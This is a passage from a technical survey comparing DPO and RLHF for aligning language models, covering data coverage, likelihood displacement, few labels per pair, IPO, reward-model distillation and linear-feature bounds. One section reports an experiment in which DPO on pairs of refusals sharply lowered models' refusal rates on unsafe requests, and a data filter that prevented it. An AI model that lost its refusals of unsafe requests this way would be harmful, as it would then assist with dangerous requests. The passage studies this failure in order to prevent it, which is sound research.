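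The construction lowers the implicit reward of every covered response by the same small amount δ. This multiplies each of their probabilities by exp(−δ/β) and gives the remainder to the uncovered response. With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.0001 and the uncovered response gets 2% of the probability.

The theorem assumes that DPO's implicit reward is nearly correct, up to a fixed normalising constant. This favours DPO more than real labels would, because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Without this assumption, the uncovered response could receive almost all the probability, as "Vienna" can.

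However, the infinite loss comes entirely from the KL penalty. In the toy case, a policy that gives a bad answer 2% of the time loses only about 0.02 of expected reward. A language model gives every response some positive probability, so its penalised gap is finite. The largest possible gap in the toy case is about 3.0, for a policy that always answers "Vienna". If π_ref produced "Vienna" once in a billion samples, the largest gap would be about 11.

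Xu, Fu and colleagues had already given a simpler counterexample in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). Their reference policy gives three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the dataset is a single pair in which the first response beats the second. If a policy gives those two responses probabilities a and b, its DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is lowest when b = 0, for any positive a, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) is optimal. RLHF can't produce this policy because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the third response at zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the RLHF solutions are a proper subset of the DPO solutions.

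Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods can have the same optima on any dataset. The result above differs because its reference policy contains a zero. If π_ref gives every response positive probability, every DPO solution is also the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, which fits the pairs just as well. In the toy case, RLHF would reach the policy with 90% "Vienna" if the reward model gave the three answers scores of −0.87, −1.87 and 2.25. For a language model, then, the two methods can differ only because of limits on the reward or how training proceeds.

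Song and colleagues acknowledge that their separation between RLHF and DPO depends on such a limit. They bound only the explicit reward, and note that RLHF would fail too if its reward for the uncovered response could grow without limit. They argue that this choice matches practice, because a policy's log-ratios have no natural equivalent of reward clipping. If DPO's implicit rewards stayed within ±1 in the toy case, "Vienna" would have a probability of at most 7.4%. The theorem therefore covers the usual implementations of the two methods, and might not apply to a version of DPO that limits its implicit rewards.

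With global coverage, the problem disappears in principle, as the previous section's O(C_glo √ε_r) bound on DPO's gap implies. Every response appears in the data at some minimum rate, so a wrong implicit reward for any of them worsens the fit. Similarly, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that, for a finite set of responses, the DPO loss has a single minimiser if the sampling distribution and the reference policy both give every response positive probability. Even rare comparisons with "Vienna" would therefore determine s, given enough of them. But the bound is weak when such comparisons are rare. With C_glo = 100, it falls below the largest possible gap only once the typical error in reward differences is under about 0.03.

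When the preference data cover the possible responses poorly, whether DPO is safe depends on which of the tied policies it reaches. Zeng and colleagues repeat the three-response counterexample and conclude that nobody should use DPO in such cases. Taken literally, this advice would rule out DPO for any task with long responses, since no dataset covers those well.

### Which of the tied policies training reaches

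In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan and colleagues object that Song and colleagues prove only that a bad policy exists, and that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output it. (Gopalan and colleagues locate a different failure, which can occur even with perfect coverage, in the limited capacity of the policy.)

The toy case supports the objection, at least for the simplest kind of model. Such a model stores one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer and computes probabilities by exponentiating the logits and rescaling. A DPO gradient step raises the preferred answer's logit, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount, and leaves the logit of "Vienna" unchanged. Starting from π_ref, training ends at about (0.877, 0.116, 0.006). "Vienna" becomes less likely, and the penalised gap is only 0.001.

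When each response has its own logit, training on one pair always raises the preferred response's probability. It can also raise an untested response's probability, but only while the preferred response is less likely than the rejected one. In that case, the rejected response loses more probability than the preferred one gains. The untested responses share the difference in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related result for a single DPO update. It also reports an experiment in which preferred responses became more likely, rejected ones became less likely, and a third response that started with a high probability became more likely too.

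A neural network computes the logits of all responses from shared weights. Suppose it represents each answer by two features, "Australian" and "capital city", and training adjusts one weight per feature. "Canberra" has the values (1, 1) and "Sydney" has (1, 0). "Vienna" has (0, 3), perhaps because the pretraining text mentions it as a capital far more often than Canberra. "Canberra" and "Sydney" differ only in the second feature, so DPO increases only the "capital city" weight.

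By the time the margin between the two recorded answers is correct, the logit of "Canberra" has risen by 2 and that of "Vienna" by 6. The policy then gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.450, "Sydney" 0.060 and "Vienna" 0.491. During training, the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.50 to 0.66 and then falls to 0.45, while its margin over "Sydney" keeps growing.

RLHF produced this same policy in the previous section, using a reward model that scored "Vienna" at 3. A linear reward model with these two features, trained from zero on the same comparisons, would give "Vienna" that score. In that case, DPO and RLHF generalise wrongly in the same way.

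Xu and colleagues observed a similar effect in an experiment with eight prompts, eight responses and only a few comparisons per prompt. The policy was a small neural network, so an update for one response could change the probabilities of others. DPO raised the probability of one untested response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also assigned too high a reward to some untested responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

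### Likelihood displacement

Many researchers have found that the preferred response becomes less likely during DPO training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on the problem. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both decrease. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

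Researchers had previously attributed drops in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After supervised training on the preferred answers, they ran DPO with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

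| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
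| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The displacement was benign when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, even where it was very large. But when the two had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred one.

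Their theory explains this through the last step of a language model's computation. The network turns the prompt into a vector h, and each token z has its own vector W_z. The logit of z is the inner product of W_z and h. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, where w is the preferred token and l the rejected one. Apart from a term that is the same for all the other tokens, this changes the log-probability of token z in proportion to

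⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩.

If w and l are similar, most of what they have in common cancels in the difference. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of the negative meaning. The remainder can point towards "Yes". The preferred token gains little from each step, because W_w has only a small component in the direction of the remainder. Similarly, in the toy case, "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both Australian, so that feature cancels and can't stop "Vienna" from gaining probability.

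For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let H_w be the sum of the vectors h that the network computes at each position of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

A higher CHES score means the two responses are more similar, and the theory predicts more displacement. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as free parameters and sets several coefficients to one, so the prediction needed an empirical test. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, by CHES score and trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. All three models lost more probability on the preferred responses when trained on higher-scoring subsets. Training on the lowest-scoring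 subsets made the preferred responses more likely. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted the effect.

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model being trained and used a judge model to rank refusals above compliant answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar.

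This is the toy case on a larger scale. A pair of refusals doesn't compare refusing with complying, so a compliant answer to that request plays the same role as "Vienna". The result also shows that sampling responses from the starting policy doesn't guarantee useful coverage. The model produced compliant answers often enough, but few comparisons paired one with a refusal.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so the filter mostly kept the comparisons that tested the intended behaviour. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a range of models also avoided displacement.

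### Other accounts of where the probability goes

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that the DPO loss itself is unbalanced. Write π₊ and π₋ for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. They show that

(∂L/∂π₋) / (∂L/∂π₊) = −π₊/π₋.

When the preferred response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is 100 times as large in magnitude as the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability. This suggests that DPO gradually turns into a method that only suppresses rejected responses. The preferred response then becomes less likely too, because the two responses share many tokens, and the lost probability spreads over unseen responses. The derivatives of a reward model's loss with respect to its two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, which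 suggests that reward models don't have this problem.

Comparing DPO's probabilities with a reward model's scores is misleading, because a score corresponds to a log-probability in DPO. The DPO loss has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities, just as the reward model's loss does with respect to the two scores. The methods differ because only a policy's probabilities have to sum to 1, so any probability that the recorded responses lose must go to other responses.

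In their experiments on a small model with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the data, the preferred responses first gained probability and then lost it to the unseen ones. The test was extreme because it made hundreds of passes over the same data, whereas real DPO runs usually make about one.

Yan and colleagues also trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematical problems, with GPT-4 grading the answers. On average over two test sets, the 13-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 32.2% of problems before DPO. Training on pairs sampled from the model itself raised this to 37.1%, while training on reference solutions paired with wrong answers from a different model lowered it to 26.8%. The source of the pairs mattered much less for the 33-billion-parameter model, which rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own samples and to 46.6% with the other pairs.

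Xu and colleagues found a similar mismatch on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. After DPO, a Llama-2-7B model that had first been trained on a different dataset gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Training the model on safe responses from SafeRLHF before DPO raised this to 71.8% and also improved helpfulness. Part of that gain probably came from imitating safe responses rather than from a closer match between the model and the preference data.

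Accounts differ on where the displaced probability goes. Yan and colleagues describe it as spreading randomly over unseen responses. The squeezing effect identified by Ren and Sutherland would instead concentrate it on the response that is already most likely under the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this effect as taking probability from every other response.

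When two responses open with different tokens, the model predicts their later tokens in different contexts. When DPO pushes down a token in the rejected response, there may be no preferred token in the same context for it to push up. Lowering the rejected token's log-probability then raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. A token with probability 0.6 gets 60 times the increase of one with probability 0.01, so the most likely alternative becomes even more dominant. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Preferred and rejected responses both lost probability while the model's output concentrated on high-confidence text.

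The two accounts have different implications for coverage. The model's most likely response is one that π_ref produces often, so new samples from π_ref would probably include it and annotators could check it. Rare responses are much harder to check. Razin and colleagues say it is difficult to predict in general which kind of response will gain probability, and so far nobody seems to have done so.

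### When both recorded responses should lose probability

Training can be right to lower the preferred response's probability, because that response was preferred to only one alternative and both may be poor. Even if an annotator prefers "Sydney" to "Vienna", the ideal policy lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.49 to 0.117, because "Canberra" is better than either.

Some decline is also unavoidable. Averaged over responses from π_ref, the change in log-probability is

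E_π_ref[log(π/π_ref)] = −KL(π_ref‖π),

which is never positive. Any method that changes the policy, including RLHF, therefore makes the reference policy's own responses less likely on average. In the toy case, even π* lowers their average log-probability by 0.43. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* cites an analysis that uses this identity to conclude that DPO inevitably lowers the preferred responses.

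That conclusion requires the preferred responses to have the same distribution as samples from π_ref, which is roughly true if the model has just learned to imitate them. Song and colleagues consider it more realistic that π_ref generated both responses in each pair. The average over both responses must then fall, but the average over the preferred ones can still rise, as it did in the low-CHES subsets.

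*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a more precise rule for idealised DPO with unlimited labels. A small training step raises a response's probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current policy implies, and lowers it if the response wins less often. For example, a response that wins 73% of the time loses probability if the policy implies a 90% win rate.

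Song and colleagues go further and show that lowering the probability of both recorded responses can be the right way to find a better one. Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. The true reward weights the features by 1 and 10, so the responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The published proof prints the weights in the wrong order.) The data contain only the first two responses.

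Comparisons of those two responses show that moving half a unit of weight from the first feature to the second adds 4.5 to the reward. Moving another half unit gives the third response, so a linear model predicts that its reward is higher by another 4.5. With β = 1, DPO gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. Both recorded responses have lost nearly all their probability to the third, which is the best of the three although no annotator saw it.

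The calculation is the same as in the toy case with features. DPO raises the probability of "Vienna" by extrapolating from its being a capital, and raises that of the third response here by extrapolating from the second feature. The two cases differ in whether the true reward follows the features. Song and colleagues call the condition on the data global coverage under linear function approximation. It holds when the recorded responses vary in every direction of the feature space, even if they include only a few of the possible responses.

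A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features confirmed the effect. Its 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 responses, and the best response was among the other 50. DPO and RLHF both made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely.

A second simulation used DPO on 500 responses without shared features and compared only half of them. The average probability of the other half rose, although the data contained no information about whether those responses were good. The cause is unclear. Plain gradient steps on separate logits, starting from equal probabilities, would have made the untested half less likely, so some other detail of the setup must be responsible.

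*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss has no explicit gradient signal to raise the probability of good responses that are missing from the comparisons. Any such improvement has to come from generalisation, and it is hard to predict whether a real network's features will help or hurt. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that displacement is especially harmful there because most alternatives to a correct response are wrong.

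### Penalising the free probability

If DPO does poorly partly because nothing constrains the probability of untested responses, constraining it should help even without new preference labels. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on recorded pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and adds a KL penalty estimated on those samples. It uses no labels for the new responses and no reward model. HyPO comes from a constrained version of DPO that allows only policies within a KL of 2R′/β from π_ref, the limit that the bounded-reward lemma guarantees for RLHF. Song and colleagues prove that this constrained version has the same O(C_ε √ε_r) bound as RLHF.

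In the toy case, even a very weak penalty of this kind would break the tie among the policies that fit the comparisons equally well, in favor of the one closest to π_ref. That policy answers "Vienna" 1.4% of the time, more than the ideal 0.2%, because the penalty contains no information about whether "Vienna" is a good answer.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate was 44.39% for DPO and 50.50% for HyPO, and the KL from the reference policy was 68.95 for DPO and 48.98 for HyPO. With 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO again had a higher win rate (46.44% versus 42.17%) and a lower KL (27.07 versus 44.90). HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO when training continued for five passes over the data.

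Because the new samples had no labels, the gain can't have come from extra information about preferences. But a larger β would also have kept DPO closer to π_ref, and the compared policies ended at very different KL values. The experiment therefore shows that more regularisation helped, but not that it had to use new samples. HyPO's win rate remained below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may generalise better than DPO's implicit one, which would be a separate advantage of RLHF.

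Guo and colleagues constrain the probability of unrecorded responses without sampling. They show that the DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms, one that depends on the labels and one that holds the policy near π_ref. The second term needs no labels, so it could apply to every response, but standard DPO computes it only on recorded pairs. Their method, PRO, treats all the unrecorded responses as one group and includes it in the second term. At the optimum, the group's probability relative to π_ref lies between those of the preferred and rejected responses. In the toy case, this would keep "Vienna" below 2%.

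In an experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's data, responses became much longer and the win rate fell as DPO training went on, but under PRO both stayed roughly level. KTO scores responses one at a time and so should not have the same underdetermination, yet its average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate fell by 6.64%. Underdetermination is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the decline.

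A simpler remedy is to add a supervised loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred responses. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering the pairs raised refusal rates further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that such a loss largely suppressed the decline in the probability of preferred responses, but does not test training without it.

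There is little evidence that these remedies improve DPO in general. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after a correction for multiple tests. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be harmless in ordinary instruction-following, in which case preventing it would help little there.

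## Few labels per comparison and the weakening of the KL penalty

Even when both responses appear in the data, having only a few labels can badly exaggerate the difference between them. In the toy case, annotators choose "Canberra" over "Sydney" 73.1% of the time, but with a single label for the pair, one answer has an observed win rate of 100%.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain what this does to DPO. Suppose k annotators compare the same two responses and n of them choose the first. The Bradley–Terry loss on that pair is lowest when the reward difference is

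m = log[n/(k − n)],

which is infinite if n = k. For DPO, m is the difference in implicit rewards, so its optimum satisfies

π(y_l)/π(y_w) = [π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)] · exp(−m/β).

When m is finite, a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. When m is infinite, the right-hand side is zero for every β, so the rejected response loses all its probability despite the KL penalty.

Small groups of annotators often agree by chance:

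| Labels per pair | Chance that all agree, if the true preference is 73% | Chance that all agree, if it is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 91% |
| 5 | 21% | 77% |
| 10 | 4% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 36% |

When each pair of responses has only one label, every preference looks certain. If annotators prefer the better response 73% of the time, 27% of the labels favour the worse one, and on those pairs DPO pushes the probability of the better response towards zero.

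In one experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared each pair of three responses once, with consistent results, and trained a small policy for 18,000 steps. At every β they tried, the DPO policy ended up always choosing the response that had won both its comparisons. They expect responses that lose every comparison to be more common in real data, where many responses appear only once and lose. The DPO loss pushes the probability of such a response towards zero, although one loss is weak evidence that it is bad.

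More labels on the same pair solve the problem if the true reward is bounded, because someone eventually disagrees, but not if every possible annotator would agree. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best fit to unlimited labels is the log-odds of the true preference, which is infinite when that preference is 100%. Song and colleagues exclude this case from their theorems by assuming a bounded true reward.

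### The same divergence in a reward model

All of this also applies to RLHF, since its reward model is trained with the same loss. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example that matches the toy case. Three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. An unregularized reward model with a separate score for each response accurately learns the difference between the first and second, but makes the difference between the first and third infinite. The single label has a 27% chance of being wrong, in which case the third response gets an infinitely higher score than the first. RLHF then always produces the third response, whatever β is.

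Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that both RLHF and DPO are vulnerable in principle, but argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because its reward model underfits. The scores that would minimise the loss are infinite, but regularization keeps the actual scores finite. Their experiments compare DPO only with the alternative they propose, and so don't test this explanation.

The explanation is plausible because the KL penalty becomes effective again whenever the reward difference is finite. If clipping keeps scores between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 2. For two responses that are equally likely under π_ref, RLHF then leaves the rejected one with at least 1.8% of the probability at β = 0.5, and at least 40% at β = 5. Whatever limits the reward model therefore protects RLHF, and some of the same limits can be applied to DPO.

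### Which protections DPO can copy

Early stopping is easy to apply to DPO. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) solves the equation for DPO training on a single pair and finds that the implicit reward difference grows only as the logarithm of training time. Reaching a difference of 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. A DPO policy stopped at a difference of 5 is the optimum for a finite implicit reward, just as an RLHF policy is the optimum for a finite explicit one. Reward models need early stopping too. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward model's test loss got worse after one pass over the data.

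DPO can also use soft labels. Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, which gives the implicit reward difference a finite target of log[(1 − ε)/ε], or 2.2 when ε = 0.1. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane added this kind of smoothing to SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. With ε set to 0.05 in advance, smoothed SimPO had the highest average score of the methods they compared on an instruction-following test, for all three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

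Clipping is harder to carry over from RLHF to DPO. A clipped reward model can't give the policy optimiser a score outside its range. If the DPO loss clips differences in implicit reward at some cap, pairs beyond the cap contribute no gradient, but updates for other pairs can still push the policy past it. Wills and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds for DPO with clipped scores, but turning those scores into a policy requires the partition function Z, which DPO was designed to avoid.

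Ideally, the protection would also depend on the number of labels. Conservative DPO sets the same target for a pair with one label as for a pair with a hundred unanimous labels. With a quadratic penalty on the reward difference m, the best m grows with the number of unanimous labels. If we add 0.05m² to the summed loss for a pair, the best m is about 1.6 after one label, 2.8 after five and 5.2 after a hundred.

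Zhu and colleagues get a similar effect by gradually replacing the hard labels with the model's own predictions during training. The model learns frequent comparisons before their labels change much, while rare comparisons have little influence. They developed the method for reward models, but it changes only the labels, so it should be possible to use it with DPO.

### IPO and its finite target

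The alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces the reward in the KL-regularized objective with a response's probability of beating one drawn from the data distribution. This probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty never becomes negligible by comparison. They show that the new objective leads to a simple loss on preference pairs:

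L_IPO(π) = average over pairs of (h − 1/(2β))²,

where h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, but the IPO loss rises once h passes 1/(2β). Under IPO, the target difference in implicit reward is therefore ½ for every pair.

The table below shows the probability each method gives the rejected response after one label. The two responses are equally likely under π_ref, the true reward difference is 1, and the label is correct.

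| β | DPO | RLHF with scores clipped to ±1 | IPO | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 × 10^−9 | 0.007 | 5 × 10^−5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

*C2-DPO* (2025) argues that IPO avoids the vanishing penalty only because it implicitly uses soft labels. This is consistent with the fact that conservative DPO with ε = 0.38 has the same target as IPO, ½.

IPO's target stays finite, but it is a different policy from π*. With unlimited labels and a true preference probability p, IPO's optimum has h = (2p − 1)/(2β). At p = 0.731 and β = 0.5 this is 0.46, while π* has h = 2. Using a smaller β in IPO narrows the gap, but no single β closes it for every pair, because IPO's target is linear in p and the Bradley–Terry reward difference is not.

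*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues against using the same target for every pair, because doing so pushes apart responses of nearly equal quality and limits the separation between responses of very different quality.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that more evidence that one response is better than another can shrink the gap IPO learns between them. Suppose the data show that B beats A and that C beats B. IPO fits both pairs exactly, which puts C two target margins above A. Adding a label showing that C beats A pulls that gap toward one target margin, and the best fit is 1⅓.

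IPO also does nothing about missing responses, and Song and colleagues prove that, like DPO, it can fail without global coverage.

### Loss curvature

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, compare the DPO and IPO losses more generally. Their benchmark is a policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair separately, and they assume that the policy class contains it. This benchmark is π* for DPO with Bradley–Terry labels, and the policy with h = (2p − 1)/(2β) for IPO.

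They bound the KL divergence from the benchmark to the learned policy. When the excess loss ε is small, the bound is roughly proportional to

√(Cε/c),

where C measures how well the data cover the benchmark's responses and c is the curvature of the loss. This coverage condition involves only one policy, so it may seem weaker than the global coverage that Song and colleagues require for DPO. But π* gives every response some probability, so if the responses share no features, leaving "Vienna" out of the data still makes C infinite.

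Curvature matters because a flat loss barely distinguishes very different policies. The DPO loss is 0.0009 at an implicit reward difference of 7 and 0.00005 at 10. With β = 0.1, raising the difference from 7 to 10 makes the rejected response about 10^13 times less likely relative to the preferred one. The curvature of DPO's logistic loss falls from 0.25 at a difference of 0 to about 0.0009 at 7, while the curvature of the squared loss is constant.

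This favours IPO over DPO, but it doesn't favour RLHF, whose reward model normally uses the logistic loss too. A smaller bound for IPO also doesn't mean that its policy is closer to π*, because the two bounds measure distances from different benchmarks.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the losses on the TL;DR summarization task with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge the summaries. DPO and IPO improved at a similar rate at first, but DPO peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO stayed close to its best performance. By the end of training, the average h was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. Under DPO, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell sharply.

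Part of the difference in h comes from using different values of β, 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO. Measured in implicit reward, the averages are 7.3 for DPO and 2.3 for IPO. The best β for DPO was the smallest of the three tested, so the search may have missed a better value. DPO did well until about step 2,000, so early stopping would have prevented most of the damage. The practical advantage of IPO in this experiment is that its performance depends much less on when training stops.

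### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues get finite targets from an explicit reward model r̂. They train it on the preference pairs, then fit the policy by minimising the average of

( r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) − β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )².

Distillation needs no reinforcement learning and no samples from the current policy. If the training pairs cover every possible response, the minimiser is the RLHF optimum for r̂. Unlike IPO, distillation can set a different target for each pair, using what the reward model learned from similar pairs. These targets are finite only because training or regularization keeps the reward model's scores finite, so distillation would also fail on Zhu's example if the reward model were trained to convergence.

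To test distillation on biased data, Fisch and colleagues relabelled TL;DR pairs with an "oracle" reward model and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The oracle tended to score longer summaries higher. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method produced policies with higher oracle rewards than DPO or IPO. When it won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

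Finite targets can't fully explain this result, because IPO has them too. The explicit reward model probably also generalised better, which may be an advantage of RLHF regardless of the number of labels per pair. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without the artificial bias, single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons.

### Wrong labels

Some disagreement comes from mistakes rather than close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used an automatic tool that flagged 39% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data as possible errors. The share of actual mistakes is probably lower, because even a careful annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the worse of two responses 27% of the time when the reward difference is 1.

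Wrong labels can keep DPO's optimum finite. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane show that if a fraction ε of otherwise unanimous labels is flipped at random, the optimum moves from infinity to log[(1 − ε)/ε], the same target that label smoothing gives. But their calculation averages over many labels. If each pair has only one label and the model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, no correct labels offset a flipped one, and training drives the probability of the better response towards zero.

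*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO under noisy labels. It assumes linear rewards for RLHF and a matching class of policies for DPO, so both methods reduce to logistic regression. If labels flip at random with a known probability q, a corrected loss removes the bias, but the random error in both methods grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q). Reaching the same accuracy as with clean labels takes about 2.8 times as many labels at q = 0.2 and 25 times as many at q = 0.4. If an adversary chooses which labels to change, both methods have an error that more data can't remove.

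The main difference between the methods in these bounds is that RLHF needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with, while DPO needs good coverage of every policy in the class. However, the RLHF result is for a pessimistic version that, unlike standard RLHF, optimises against the worst reward consistent with the data. The analysis also bounds the parameters of both models, which rules out the infinite rewards that unanimous labels would otherwise produce.

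## Sample size and dimension when rewards and policies are linear

Logistic regression with d unknown weights and n observations has a squared error of about d/n, so a method with more weights to estimate needs more data. RLHF and DPO both become logistic regression in the linear setting of the previous section, so we can compare their data requirements by counting the weights each must estimate.

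Nika and colleagues carry out this comparison. They describe each response by d_R numbers, or features, written φ(x, y), and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

r*(x, y) = ω·φ(x, y), with values between 0 and 1.

Policies are loglinear in their own d_P features, ψ(x, y), meaning that π_θ(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)). RLHF estimates the d_R weights in ω from n comparisons, and DPO estimates the d_P weights in θ. The feature vectors have length at most 1, ω has length at most F, and θ has length at most B. The analysis also assumes that the reference policy is loglinear and that the policy features can express every reward the reward features can, so that the policy class contains π*.

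### Coverage along feature directions

A comparison provides information about the weights only through the difference between the two responses' features. The covariance matrix of these differences is

Σ_R = (1/n) Σ (φ_w − φ_l)(φ_w − φ_l)ᵀ,

where φ_w and φ_l are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. For each direction in feature space, this matrix gives the average squared difference between paired responses along that direction. Let s be the smallest such average over all directions, which is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_R. The coverage number is then

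Λ_R = 1/√(s + λ),

where λ is a small positive constant that keeps it finite. Λ_P is the same quantity for the policy features. A larger coverage number means worse coverage.

The toy case with two features shows the effect of a missing direction. "Canberra" has the values (1, 1) for "Australian" and "capital city", "Sydney" has (1, 0) and "Vienna" has (0, 3). (Rescaling would bring their lengths below 1.) A linear reward with weights of 3 and 1 ranks all three answers correctly. It gives them scores of 4, 3 and 3, which are the true rewards plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

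But every comparison of "Canberra" with "Sydney" has the same feature difference, (0, 1), so these comparisons determine the weight on "capital city" but not the weight on "Australian". If the "Australian" weight starts at zero, training leaves it there, which is why "Vienna" received a score of 3 earlier. Here s = 0, so the coverage number is 1/√λ. If 1% of the comparisons paired "Canberra" with "Vienna" instead, s would be about 0.01 and the coverage number about 10.

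### The two bounds

Nika and colleagues bound the unpenalised gap. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the terms in λ, their estimation terms are

- Λ_R √(d_R/n) for RLHF,
- Λ_P d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Each method also has a regularization bias, because it targets π* rather than the policy with the highest expected reward, π_opt. This bias is at most β KL(π_opt‖π_ref). In the toy case with β = 0.5, this bound is 0.35 and the bias is 0.119.

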